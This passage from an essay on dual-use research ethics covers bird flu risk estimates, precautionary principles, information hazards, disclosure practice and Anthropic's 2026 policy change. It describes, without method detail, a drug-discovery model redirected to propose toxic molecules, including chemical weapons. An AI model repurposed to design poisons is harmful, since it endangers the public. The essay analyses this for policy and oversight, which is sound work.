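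Some philosophers nevertheless give intentions a large role through the doctrine of double effect. Suzanne Uniacke, also in Rappert and Selgelid's volume, sets out the four conditions under which it permits an action with both a good and a bad effect. The action must not be wrong in itself, the agent must not intend the bad effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and the good must be important enough to compensate for the bad.

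In Uniacke's example, a driver whose brakes have failed swerves to avoid a group of children and hits a pedestrian. She does not intend to harm the pedestrian, because her plan would still have succeeded if the pedestrian had escaped unhurt. Similarly, a vaccine researcher does not intend the misuse of her results, because her plans do not depend on it. Uniacke does not think dual-use dilemmas are standard cases of double effect, and one difference is that the driver hits the pedestrian herself, while someone else would misuse the research. Even if the doctrine applies, good intentions satisfy only part of it, and the researcher must still show that the benefit is important enough.

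The case for judging research by what it could enable is that a published method works equally well for every reader, whatever its author intended. Reviewers can test what a model does more easily than they can verify motives, and they cannot question the future users whose motives matter most. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn’t Enough* (2026) also argues against focusing narrowly on intent, because risks depend partly on how institutions organise and reward research.

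Defensive researchers reasonably object to this approach because a team that wants to warn the government about AI-designed poisons may need to build the same thing as a team that wants to use them. If a rule forbids both projects, the attackers will ignore it and only the defenders will stop. Impact Ethics also warns that when people use "dual use" to accuse researchers of recklessness, researchers may stop talking about risks at all.

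The complaint is a good argument against banning everything with a dangerous capability, but a weaker one against reviewing it. A reviewer can examine both projects because of what they could enable, then take their purposes into account. A genuine defensive purpose usually affects how a team works in ways she can check. For instance, a team that only wants to test a safeguard has no need to post its model online and should be willing to use a less dangerous substitute if one would answer the question.

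### A drug-discovery model turned to poisons

One well-known AI experiment raises nearly all of these issues. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, runs a conference series on new technology and arms control. The organisers invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small US company, to speak about how people might misuse AI for drug discovery. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a 2022 paper by Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins, says the company had been "naive" and had never thought about such misuse.

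The company had a model that proposed new drug molecules and normally avoided toxic ones. To prepare the talk, the team made it favour toxicity instead. In less than six hours the model proposed 40,000 molecules, including known chemical weapons and new compounds that it predicted would be more toxic. Nobody made or tested any of them. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect such a model, but not that the new compounds were as toxic as predicted.

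The team ran a test and then reported it. Kuhlau's conditions apply somewhat differently to each decision.

| Condition for a duty to prevent the harm | Running the test | Reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Professional responsibility | Met: it was the company's own model | Met: the authors chose what to submit |
| Capacity | Met: the team could have declined | Partly met: they could withhold details but could not take back the idea |
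| Foreseeable harm | Weak: someone would have to obtain the results and make a compound | Stronger: a paper can reach people with bad intentions |
| Harm greater than benefits | Probably not met, if the results stayed secure | Depends on how much detail they published |
| No easier means | Doubtful: known chemical weapons already exist | Doubtful for the same reason, and similar software was already public |

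The last condition does most to excuse the team. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and added that we already have enough of them. If he is right, an attacker would gain little from a list of untested molecules, and the company had no duty to avoid producing such a list. His point would be weaker if some new compound had an advantage over the known ones, but the experiment could not show whether any did.

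It is harder to say whether the team needed to run the computation at all. They could have described the possibility in a talk without it. A working demonstration was presumably more persuasive, though a much smaller one might have persuaded people just as well. The team's purpose passes Uniacke's test, because the warning would succeed even if nobody ever made any of the molecules.

Reporting the result brought clear benefits. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* records that the authors briefed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The paper also had more scrutiny than most. Spiez Laboratory approved it before submission, the authors left out details of the method, and the editor and reviewers then removed more. This seems right, because the warning lost little without those details and misuse became less likely.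 However, the extensive press coverage spread the idea to the public, including people who might want to try it.

A reviewer who applied Kuhlau's conditions only to these two decisions would miss that the company had already failed to consider misuse when it built models of toxicity and worked on neurotoxins. The team did not foresee the danger, but an expert in chemical weapons could have, and we judge what was reasonably foreseeable by the expert's standard. The duty to consider misuse therefore applied well before the invitation from Spiez. Ekins now recommends assessing benefits and risks before such work starts. He says publishing the work led more people to discuss dual use, but he also asks whether it should have been published at all.

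## Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

Ekins's advice to assess benefits and risks before the work starts does not specify how to compare them. The usual standard is proportionality, which requires a research project's expected benefits to justify its risks. A reviewer can make the comparison exact by calculating expected values, as in Selgelid's bird flu example. The calculation is simple, but the result often depends on a probability that nobody knows.

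### A verdict that flips

In an invented example, researchers expect a project to save 10,000 lives, but it also carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a pandemic that would kill 50 million people. The expected loss is 50 million divided by 10,000, or 5,000 lives, so the project should go ahead. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is 50,000 lives and the project should stop. The expected loss equals the expected benefit when the chance is 1 in 5,000.

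No reviewer could say with confidence whether the project's risk is above or below that line. When an event has never happened in n trials, statisticians usually take 3/n as its highest plausible rate. To show that the risk is below 1 in 5,000, a reviewer would therefore need 15,000 similar projects, none of which had started a pandemic. For a new type of AI model, there may be no similar projects.

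Expected value also ignores how a loss is spread over the possible outcomes. *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research* (Rozell, 2015) points out that a 0.1 percent chance of 999 deaths has the same expected toll as a 99.9 percent chance of one death, although the two are ethically distinct and call for different policies. A reviewer can include some of the difference in the calculation, for instance by adding the deaths that follow when a pandemic overwhelms hospitals. But if she would accept a higher expected toll to avoid any chance of a mass catastrophe, she is no longer deciding by expected value and needs another rule.

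### Two estimates of the same risk

Scientists faced the same difficulty on a much larger scale when they tried to estimate the danger of making bird flu more transmissible. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) defended the pause in US funding for such experiments and illustrated the risk of accidents with a calculation.

One estimate of the risk that laboratory work starts a pandemic begins with the chance that a worker becomes infected. US laboratories working with dangerous pathogens had reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, over 2,044 laboratory-years. That is about a 0.2 percent chance per laboratory per year. In models of flu outbreaks, the chance that one such infection would spread out of control ranges from 5 to 60 percent. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01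 to 0.1 percent chance that a year's work in one laboratory starts a pandemic.

Past flu pandemics infected 24 to 38 percent of the world's population, and Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that an enhanced strain might kill 1 to 60 percent of the people it infected. In a population of 7 billion, that would mean 20 million to 1.6 billion deaths. (Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) corrected the original article's lower figures in *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby, Moratorium on Research*.) The expected toll is 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year. Records from a US government institute's laboratories, which had three infections in 634,500 hours of work, suggested a higher risk, of 0.05 to 0.6 percent per full-time worker per year.

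Lipsitch and Inglesby invited others to challenge these numbers. They listed reasons the risk might be lower, such as better containment and vaccinated staff, and reasons it might be higher. For example, the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other safety levels, so the true infection rate at level 3 was probably above 0.2 percent.

Ron Fouchier, the Dutch virologist who led one of the original H5N1 experiments, took up the challenge six weeks later. Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, started from the same US records but made two changes. He counted only infections with viruses, of which there were none, and he divided by people instead of laboratories, which gave a risk below 1 in 70,000 per person per year. Then he reduced the figure for the precautions at his own laboratory in Rotterdam:

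- by a factor of 10 for sealed cabinets, protective equipment, training and working in pairs;
- by 65 percent because the staff were vaccinated;
- by 80 percent because they would take antiviral drugs after any exposure.

This left a risk of about 1 in 10 million per person per year. He also divided the 5 to 60 percent chance of onward spread by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would shed less virus, by another 100 because the laboratory would quarantine the worker, and by 2 because a virus adapted to ferrets would spread less well in people. With ten people working in the laboratory, he expected an infection to spread beyond the worker less than once in 33 billion years.

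| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Accident record | 4 infections in 2,044 laboratory-years | No viral infections in 70,000 person-years |
| Chance of an infection, per laboratory-year | At least 0.2 percent | Below 1 in 1 million |
| Chance that an infected worker starts an outbreak | 5 to 60 percent | Below 0.00025 to 0.003 percent |
| Chance of both, per laboratory-year | 0.01 to 0.1 percent | Below 3 in 100 billion |

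The upper ends of the two final estimates differ by a factor of more than 30 million. On Fouchier's figures, a year of research in one laboratory would be worth the risk if it saved a single life, but on the other figures it would have to save at least 2,000 lives, and perhaps more than a million.

### Where the difference comes from

Fouchier's estimate depends mostly on three round numbers, factors of 10, 100 and 100, which together reduce the risk 100,000 times. Without them, his method would give an escape about once in 330,000 years. He called his figures conservative, but acknowledged that nobody knew exactly how effective individual safety measures were.

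Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, called the factor of 10 arbitrary. They estimated from clinical studies that vaccination and antiviral drugs would make a worker 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times. They also objected that many of the workers in the US records had already received vaccines and prompt treatment, so Fouchier had counted the same protection twice.

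His use of zero was also a mistake, because an infection rate somewhat above 1 in 2,044 could easily produce no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years by luck. The 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 0.15 percent a year, which is close to the 0.2 percent that Fouchier wanted to replace. The correct limit would be higher, since many of those laboratories did not work with viruses at level 3.

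The most important disagreement is about whether anyone would notice the infection. Quarantine and antiviral drugs help only if someone does. Suppose 5 percent of infections go unnoticed, the low end of the range that Lipsitch and Inglesby take from a published simulation. Then quarantine can reduce the chance of spread by a factor of 20 at most, however well it works in the other 95 percent of cases. Multiplying the safeguards' effects is valid only if they fail independently, but one unnoticed exposure would defeat several at once. An error could also bypass the laboratory's precautions. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff moved dangerous material out of containment because they mistakenly thought it was harmless.

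Fouchier also made reasonable points. An average over many laboratories may overstate the risk at an unusually careful one. Natural pandemics have occurred about every 30 years over the last century, so he thinks the next one is far more likely to come from nature. He also noted that laboratory infections had seldom spread. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* reports that none of the 11 infections in US laboratories between 2004 and 2010 led to another. But with only 11 cases, the chance of an infection spreading could still be as high as about one in four, and few of the pathogens involved would spread as easily as pandemic flu.

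Fouchier's final figure is hard to believe mainly because it is so small. To justify it, he would have to be almost certain that he had thought of every route out of the laboratory. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance that he was wrong and that the lowest estimate from Lipsitch and Inglesby was right would by itself make the risk more than 3,000 times his upper limit.

Later findings have mostly been closer to his critics' position. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a detailed assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which put the annual chance of a pandemic from an accident with this research in the United States at between 0.002 and 0.1 percent. Gryphon judged deliberate misuse about as serious a risk as accidents. In *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026) simulated what happens after a laboratory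 worker catches a virus like the original strain of SARS-CoV-2. Without routine testing, the infection led to an outbreak of at least 50 people in 42 percent of runs. Testing workers five times a week and isolating those who tested positive reduced this to between 12 and 19 percent, which is useful but far short of a factor of 100. The comparison is only rough because the virus was different and the model did not include Fouchier's vaccinations.

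Gryphon's range still spans a factor of 50, and a factor of 10 was enough to reverse the verdict in the invented example. Better data would narrow the range, but Rozell observes that the two camps also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Fouchier did not accept the US incidents as relevant because none combined an engineered flu virus, an actual infection and a laboratory like his. His critics thought the incidents showed how safety procedures fail in general. At a symposium in December 2014, Fouchier responded to Lipsitch's calculations by saying he preferred "no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense".

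A committee can't avoid the problem by refusing to use numbers, because approving or rejecting a project implies a view about whether the risk is small enough. Numbers at least let outsiders find the factor of 100 and ask where it came from.

### Benefits compared with what?

*Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* concludes that estimating the risks of a laboratory accident is far easier than estimating the benefits of research, because an analyst can break an accident into steps and look for data on each one, while listing the discoveries that might follow from an experiment is much harder. Benefits also depend on what happens outside the laboratory. Rozell gives the example of the 2009 flu pandemic. A year after it began, there was only enough vaccine for a quarter of the world's population.

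Lipsitch and Inglesby argued in 2014 that people were comparing the benefits of dangerous experiments with the wrong alternative, because a funder that rejects one can put the money and the scientists' time into other flu research, surveillance or vaccines. The relevant benefit is therefore how much more the experiment would achieve than the best other use of the same resources. In the invented example, suppose a safe project costing the same would save 8,000 lives. The dangerous project would then save only 2,000 more, and the highest acceptable chance of a pandemic would fall from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 25,000. Even the more optimistic estimate of the risk, 1 in 10,000, would be too high.

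Research brings benefits nobody can foresee, as scientists often point out, but safer research brings them too. Unforeseeable benefits therefore do not favour a dangerous experiment unless someone can explain why its own are likely to be better.

More specific claims are easier to test. Supporters of the H5N1 experiments hoped that the mutations they identified would help health authorities recognise dangerous strains in nature. According to Lipsitch and Inglesby's later reply, US government experts said they had sent teams to Cambodia partly because of such mutations. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that nobody knew whether the strains were more dangerous than average, or therefore whether the decision was a good one. They also saw a tension in Fouchier's defence: if a virus adapted to ferrets spreads poorly in people, the experiment is safer, but its results are a worse guide to which viruses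 threaten people. Fouchier answered that scientists can still learn from ferrets how airborne transmission works, which is a real benefit, although a less immediate one than predicting the next pandemic.

### Versions of precaution

If nobody can estimate the probability of a harm to within a factor of ten, a reviewer may want a rule that depends less on that probability. Precautionary principles, which differ greatly in strength, call for protective action before anyone has proved that a serious harm is likely.

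Under a weak version of the precautionary principle, uncertainty about a serious harm does not justify postponing reasonable protection against it. A committee could use this version to require better containment, or tests before a model's release, while still considering what the protection would cost. Under a strong version, nobody may carry out a dangerous activity until its supporters show that it is acceptably safe. The maximin rule is stricter still and requires choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In the invented example, the worst outcome of going ahead is 50 million deaths and the worst outcome of refusing is the loss of 10,000 lives. Maximin therefore rules out the project however unlikely a pandemic is, so it has the same problem with tiny risks as a strict ranking of principles.

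In 2014, the German Ethics Council, which advises the German government and parliament, concluded that the precautionary principle should mainly govern scientists' responsibility for research of concern, because nobody can rule out the use of such research for bioterrorism. Edwards (2014) reports this conclusion in *Taking Stock of Security Concerns Related to Synthetic Biology* and explains that ordinary risk assessment is difficult here because the harm depends on many people's later choices, there are too few data to assess a single experiment convincingly, and the experts' values conflict.

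Edwards reads the principle as placing the burden of proof on scientists, who must show that the research should happen and that they are doing it responsibly. The Council's proposals were more moderate than the strong precaution this suggests. It wanted a law that would define research of concern and require researchers to report to a central committee before they began certain work, which the committee could still approve.

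Kuhlau and three colleagues argued in 2011 that a precautionary principle suits dual-use research, although such principles had mostly been applied to the environment and public health. To answer complaints that these principles are vague, impractical and bad for science, they examined four elements of the principle: the threat, the uncertainty about it, the action required and how strictly the principle requires it. A rule that specifies all four need not be vague. For example, a university could decide that if experts see a credible way to use a model to design a transmissible virus, the developers must keep its weights private until independent tests are complete.

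The most serious objection to precaution is that refusing research can also lead to catastrophe. If an experiment might help stop a natural pandemic, a committee that blocks it risks millions of lives. A strong precautionary principle would then forbid both the experiment and the refusal until someone proved each safe. Maximin does not help much either, because committee members will vote differently depending on whether the worst case they imagine is an escaped virus or a vaccine that never arrives.

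Defenders of precaution can reply by limiting it to irreversible harms. A funder can restart a postponed experiment next year, but nobody can recall an escaped virus or model weights posted online. When a committee is unsure and expects to learn more soon, it makes sense to choose the option it can still change later.

This reply works well for short delays but less well for long ones. Researchers can resume their work after a pause, but the delay is irreversible for people who die waiting for a vaccine. The US pause began in October 2014 to allow time to assess the risks, and *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* records that the government did not lift it until December 2017. A precautionary pause is therefore easier to defend if whoever imposes it says what they intend to find out and when they will decide.

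### Banning a category or weighing each case

A government can also weigh the risks of a whole type of research once and then forbid it. A Scientific American commentary published during the pause argued for this approach to creating new, transmissible and virulent flu strains. It suggested that other paused experiments, such as adapting the SARS and MERS viruses to laboratory animals, might call for a different decision. The July 2026 US ban on federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research also applies to a whole category of research.

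One argument for a ban, from the bird flu dispute, is that case-by-case review encourages applicants to do as Fouchier did and give generous estimates of how much each of their own precautions reduces the risk. Fouchier may have been sincere, but a committee that sees only one laboratory's figures has little to check them against.

The other argument is that small risks add up across laboratories and years. Rozell describes a calculation by Lynn Klotz and Edward Sylvester, who assumed a 0.3 percent chance per year that a pathogen escapes from any one laboratory. A reviewer might accept that for a valuable project. But with 42 laboratories doing similar work, the chance of at least one escape reaches 80 percent in 13 years. Most escapes would not start a pandemic, but reviewers who look at one project at a time could approve a total risk that none of them would have accepted. Klotz (2015)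 made a similar point in reply to Fouchier. He put the chance that about 30 laboratories would cause a pandemic at 3 in 100,000, even if all were as safe as Fouchier's, which he thought highly unlikely. If the pandemic killed 140 million people, the expected toll would be 4,200 deaths. Fouchier (2015) complained in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time"* that Klotz had not justified scientifically how the numbers should reflect the safety measures in place.

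One weakness of bans is that someone has to decide what they cover. Scientists cannot yet reliably predict which genetic changes will make a virus more dangerous, so a ban on "dangerous" experiments will miss some and block harmless ones. The 2014 pause was fairly narrow on paper, affecting 18 of more than 250 active projects on flu and coronaviruses at the US National Institutes of Health. Even so, Lipsitch and Inglesby, who supported it, worried that officials had sent stop-work letters to projects outside the definition. Deciding what to cover would be harder for general-purpose AI models, whose dangerous abilities may appear only after training.

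A ban on a category of research seems most reasonable when the category is easy to recognise, the worst outcome is catastrophic and nearly every project in it would fail an individual review. For other research, the case for individual review is stronger, provided that someone also tracks the total risk across projects.

Reviewers can sometimes avoid the hardest estimates by looking for a safer way to answer the same question. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) derives a two-part test from the Nuremberg Code, the statement of research ethics that followed the Nazi doctors' trial. Under this test, an experiment that endangers human life must offer benefits that outweigh the risk and that scientists cannot obtain more safely. A reviewer can apply the second requirement without knowing whether the chance of a pandemic is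 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, as long as she knows that the alternative is safer and teaches almost as much.

Rozell recommends a related idea from engineering called inherent safety, which means removing a hazard instead of adding barriers around it. After one US laboratory exposed its staff to anthrax, an internal review found that the team could have used a harmless strain. This approach found some support on both sides of the flu dispute. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led the other original H5N1 study, agreed that scientists could do some of the research with less dangerous viruses or by removing functions instead of adding them. Inherent safety also protects against misuse, because there is nothing dangerous to steal. It does not work in every case, because researchers can answer some questions only by studying the dangerous version.

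### "Others will do it anyway"

A developer may accept that a project is dangerous but argue that refusing would achieve nothing, because somebody else will do the same work. This argument relies on marginal risk, the risk that a project adds to what would exist without it. Marginal risk is sensible to estimate. For example, a model that repeats a method already in a textbook adds little danger.

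The argument often goes wrong by discounting only the harm. In the invented example, suppose the chance of a pandemic is 1 in 1,000, so the expected loss is 50,000 lives, and there is a 90 percent chance that another team would otherwise run the same project. The marginal loss falls to 5,000 lives, which looks acceptable next to 10,000 lives saved. But the other team would have saved those lives too, so the marginal benefit falls to 1,000 lives, and the expected loss is still five times the benefit.

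The discount also suits misuse better than accidents. If one group has already published a method, an attacker gains little when another group publishes it again. But if two laboratories grow the same virus, it can escape from either, so the second laboratory adds roughly its full share of accident risk. Similarly, someone looking for help with a toxin gains little from a second AI model that provides the same information as the first. But a developer whose model might take harmful actions on its own adds a new source of accidents, however many competitors have built something similar.

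It is also not inevitable that others will do the work. Lipsitch and Inglesby thought that scientists in other countries would take up these experiments partly because of the prestige the first teams had won. A researcher who goes ahead because others will do the work anyway may therefore make it more likely that they do.

Considering only marginal risk can also hide a gradual increase. Suppose that each of ten successive models raises the chance of an attack by a tenth compared with the model before it, so that the chance grows about 2.6 times overall. A reviewer who compares each model only with its predecessor could reasonably call every increase small. She should also compare each model's risk with a fixed baseline, such as the risk before the first model came out.

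### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic gave the argument a prominent test in February 2026. Its original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. This was close to a strong precautionary principle, since it made safeguards a condition of continuing.

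Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that commitment, so Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It now publishes a safety roadmap and risk reports, and provides for external review. Anthropic (2026) presented the changes as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. By July 2026, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times and had kept an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

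The company's main defence was the counterfactual argument. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and reports that a board member favoured more flexible responses over binding commitments made in advance. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a company statement that also cited the lack of effective regulation. A defender could add that if the most careful developer stops, less careful ones will build the most capable models and set the standards for everyone else.

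In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely saw a broken promise, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. He also asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep. His question matters for the counterfactual argument because Anthropic's decision affects how its competitors behave.

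The defence is strongest for misuse of a model that closely resembles what competitors already sell, because an attacker could use a competitor's model if the developer paused. It is weaker for accidents, where each developer adds its own risk. The claim that careful developers make the world safer by continuing also holds only if they replace reckless ones or persuade them to improve. If their progress makes other developers hurry, everyone is worse off.

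The critics are right that a commitment to pause matters most when it is hard to keep, and it was easy to foresee in 2023 that competition would make it hard to keep. But a company's duty to keep a promise depends partly on the consequences for the rest of the world. If Anthropic honestly believed that a pause would increase the danger, it was better to change the policy openly than to ignore it later.

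If each developer promises to stop when the others stop, they can all stop together. But if each promises to stop only when it has a comfortable lead, nobody stops in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Semafor also reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators. A rule that bound every developer would remove much of this excuse, though only in the countries that enforced it.

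## Openness, secrecy and information hazards

When Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, it committed to publishing more, including reports on the risks of its models. Outsiders can learn from such a report how dangerous the company thinks a model is, and an attacker gains very little from it. Publishing the model's weights would give an attacker the model itself. People call both "transparency", and arguments about openness in dangerous research often stall because the two sides mean different things.

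### What there is to disclose

A research project produces at least seven things that somebody could publish or keep secret. Publishing some of them conflicts with safety much more than publishing others.

| Object | What an attacker gains from it | What outsiders lose if it stays secret | Conflict with safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | Knowledge that something is possible | A warning, and results to build on | Moderate, but sharp if the idea is new and easy to apply |
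| Methods and code | Steps to follow | The means to repeat the work | Sharp if detailed |
| Data | Material for training a model | The means to check and reuse results | Sharp for a small part of biological data |
| Model weights | A working tool that nobody can recall | Independent tests of the model | Sharp for models with capabilities of concern |
| Existence of the project | A hint about what to copy or steal | Any chance to ask questions | Usually weak |
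| Risk assessment | Sometimes a list of weaknesses | Grounds for judging the safeguards | Weak for conclusions, sharper for details |
| Reviewers' decision | Almost nothing | Evidence of how well review works | Weak |

The parts of a single publication also help different people. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) points out that an attacker gains most if he can use the knowledge but could not have discovered it himself. A scientific insight helps highly skilled groups that had almost reached it. Code helps less skilled people, because experts could reconstruct it from the paper. Weights help anyone who cannot afford to train the model. A team that publishes its insight but withholds the code and weights will therefore hinder amateurs more than it hinders a well-funded state programme.

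Secrecy is hardest to justify for the reviewers' decision. If a committee approves a project on two conditions and one member dissents, outsiders need that information to judge the committee, and an attacker cannot use it.

The case for publishing risk assessments is more mixed, since a thorough one may describe several ways to cause harm. Publishing tests raises a further problem, because a developer who knows the exact questions in a test for dangerous abilities can train a model to look harmless only on those questions. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) discusses this problem as Goodhart's law, the principle that once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A sensible compromise would be to publish what the test measures and how the model scored, but keep the questions private.

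### Bostrom's account of information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard", which *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition covers an accurate guide to mass-producing fake news, but not the fake news itself, because it is false. Bostrom notes that people commonly presume that spreading knowledge is good and easily overlook the exceptions, which are often subtler than physical threats.

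*Types of information hazards* summarises his categories. Three are especially relevant to research of concern:

- a data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen;
- an idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without a detailed specification;
- an attention hazard comes from drawing attention to potent ideas or data, even if people already know them.

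These categories help explain why removing details often solves only part of the problem. When Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that its drug-discovery model could propose poisons, the authors and editors cut details of the method. This reduced the data hazard but not the idea hazard, because the paper's whole point was that someone could use such a model to design toxic molecules. The press coverage then created an attention hazard.

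Attention hazards also weaken the defence that dangerous information is already public. A virus's genetic sequence is less likely to tempt anyone when it is one of millions in a database than when it appears in an article about the worst viruses ever made. But conspicuous secrecy can also attract attention, since a redacted paragraph shows readers where the sensitive information was.

Bostrom's definition of information hazards, like the broad definition of dual use, covers a great deal of harmless science. A reviewer who has identified a hazard still has to judge whether publication would help people who might exploit it more than people trying to prevent harm.

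### When publication helps the defenders

AI researchers argued about secrecy in 2019, after OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the weights of its larger versions. The company feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews. Critics, drawing on arguments from computer security, replied that attackers could easily build their own model and that defenders needed access to prepare. Two master's students at Brown University recreated GPT-2 and released their version to show that withholding it was futile.

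Shevlane and Dafoe accept that these arguments often work for software flaws, but deny that anyone can simply assume the same for AI. They argue that a publication's effect on attackers depends on whether the attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can understand and apply it. Its effect on defenders depends on the same two factors, as well as how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how easily it can spread.

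The last two conditions explain most of the differences between fields. Programmers can often fix a software flaw completely within weeks, and computers install the fix automatically. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing the locks in every building by hand. Some viruses are even harder to defend against, and Shevlane and Dafoe mention that HIV has no vaccine. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case, because the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge helps a country make a bomb but does not help its neighbour protect itself from one.

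They consider much AI misuse relatively hard to fix because it exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, which worked because people recognise each other by voice, and nobody can issue a patch for that. Automatic detectors are of limited help because a company might have to monitor its employees' calls to use one, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. The developers of Grover, a model built to write fake news so that others could learn to spot it, found that the articles that got past their detector were harder to catch afterwards unless they retrained the detector on many of them.

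Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of cases. They estimate only the effect on deliberate misuse and leave out the wider benefits of publication, such as scientific progress, so their conclusion alone does not justify secrecy. Their examples mostly involve fake text and voices, but their reasoning seems stronger for biological AI models that could help design a pandemic virus. Such a virus would exploit weaknesses in human immunity, and even when scientists can make a vaccine, somebody has to manufacture and distribute it.

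They also want researchers to disregard the argument that someone else will soon publish the same thing. A researcher should ask what decision she would want the whole field to make, which stops laboratories from using one another as an excuse to publish. They would also have researchers disregard what is already in the literature, which goes too far, because describing a published method again adds little risk.

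### "Security by obscurity"

Computer scientists who favour openness can draw on more than a century of experience. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. The opposite policy, protecting a system by hiding how it works, is called "security by obscurity". Hall and colleagues grant that hiding a well-built system can add some protection, since an attacker must first figure it out. Relying on this protection is a mistake, because a company that does so becomes overconfident and hears about fewer of its own mistakes, while others can still find flaws that nobody has published.

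The usual practice today is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes after the maker has had time to repair it. The head start matters because attackers can act quickly. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) cites a report by the security firm Rapid7, which found that attackers exploited more than half of the most widely exploited flaws within a day of their disclosure.

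Openness can also persuade people who have ignored a warning. For years, organisations posted "anonymised" records online, including the viewing histories of Netflix customers. Some experts had doubts, but Hall and colleagues report that companies and governments took the danger seriously only after researchers published attacks that identified real people in such records. This somewhat supports Collaborations Pharmaceuticals' decision to run a real demonstration.

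However, Kerckhoffs was talking about the design of a defence, and even he expected the key to stay secret. In research of concern, the secret is often closer to a weapon. If a laboratory publishes how it stores its viruses, outsiders may find faults that it can then correct. But publishing how to make a virus spread through the air teaches outsiders to exploit a weakness that no engineer can repair. Hall and colleagues acknowledge some of this, saying that fears of an existential risk from releasing AI have no analogue in computer security. They also mention a suggestion that AI is more like biosecurity because its weaknesses are similarly hard to fix. So the case against obscurity is strongest for safeguards, such as containment procedures or the software that screens DNA orders, and much weaker for dangerous results.

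Openness does not guarantee scrutiny. The security expert Bruce Schneier has observed that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix the flaws those people find.

AI researchers have been slow to adopt the better practices of computer security. Lent and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 about attacks on language technology and defences against them. None stated that its authors had warned a developer before publishing. About half did not discuss ethics, and 36 percent came without usable code, so defenders have to rebuild an attack before they can protect against it. The lack of reported warnings looks worse than it is, because many authors attacked older models or ones they had trained themselves, for which a warning would have been less urgent or pointless, and others may have given notice without mentioning it. Still, the field gets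 few of the benefits of secrecy or openness when researchers neither warn developers privately nor publish usable code for defenders.

### The H5N1 papers

The best-known attempt to withhold biological research began in 2011, when Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin submitted papers on bird flu to *Science* and *Nature*. Both teams had made H5N1 viruses that spread through the air between ferrets. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work.

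The board could not enforce this advice. The researchers and journals were willing to wait if the government could find a way to give the missing details to the scientists and health officials who needed them, but officials still had no system for doing this when the board met again in March 2012. By then a meeting at the World Health Organization had favoured full publication after a delay. The board considered revised manuscripts and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government also insisted that Fouchier obtain an export licence before sending his final version to *Science*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

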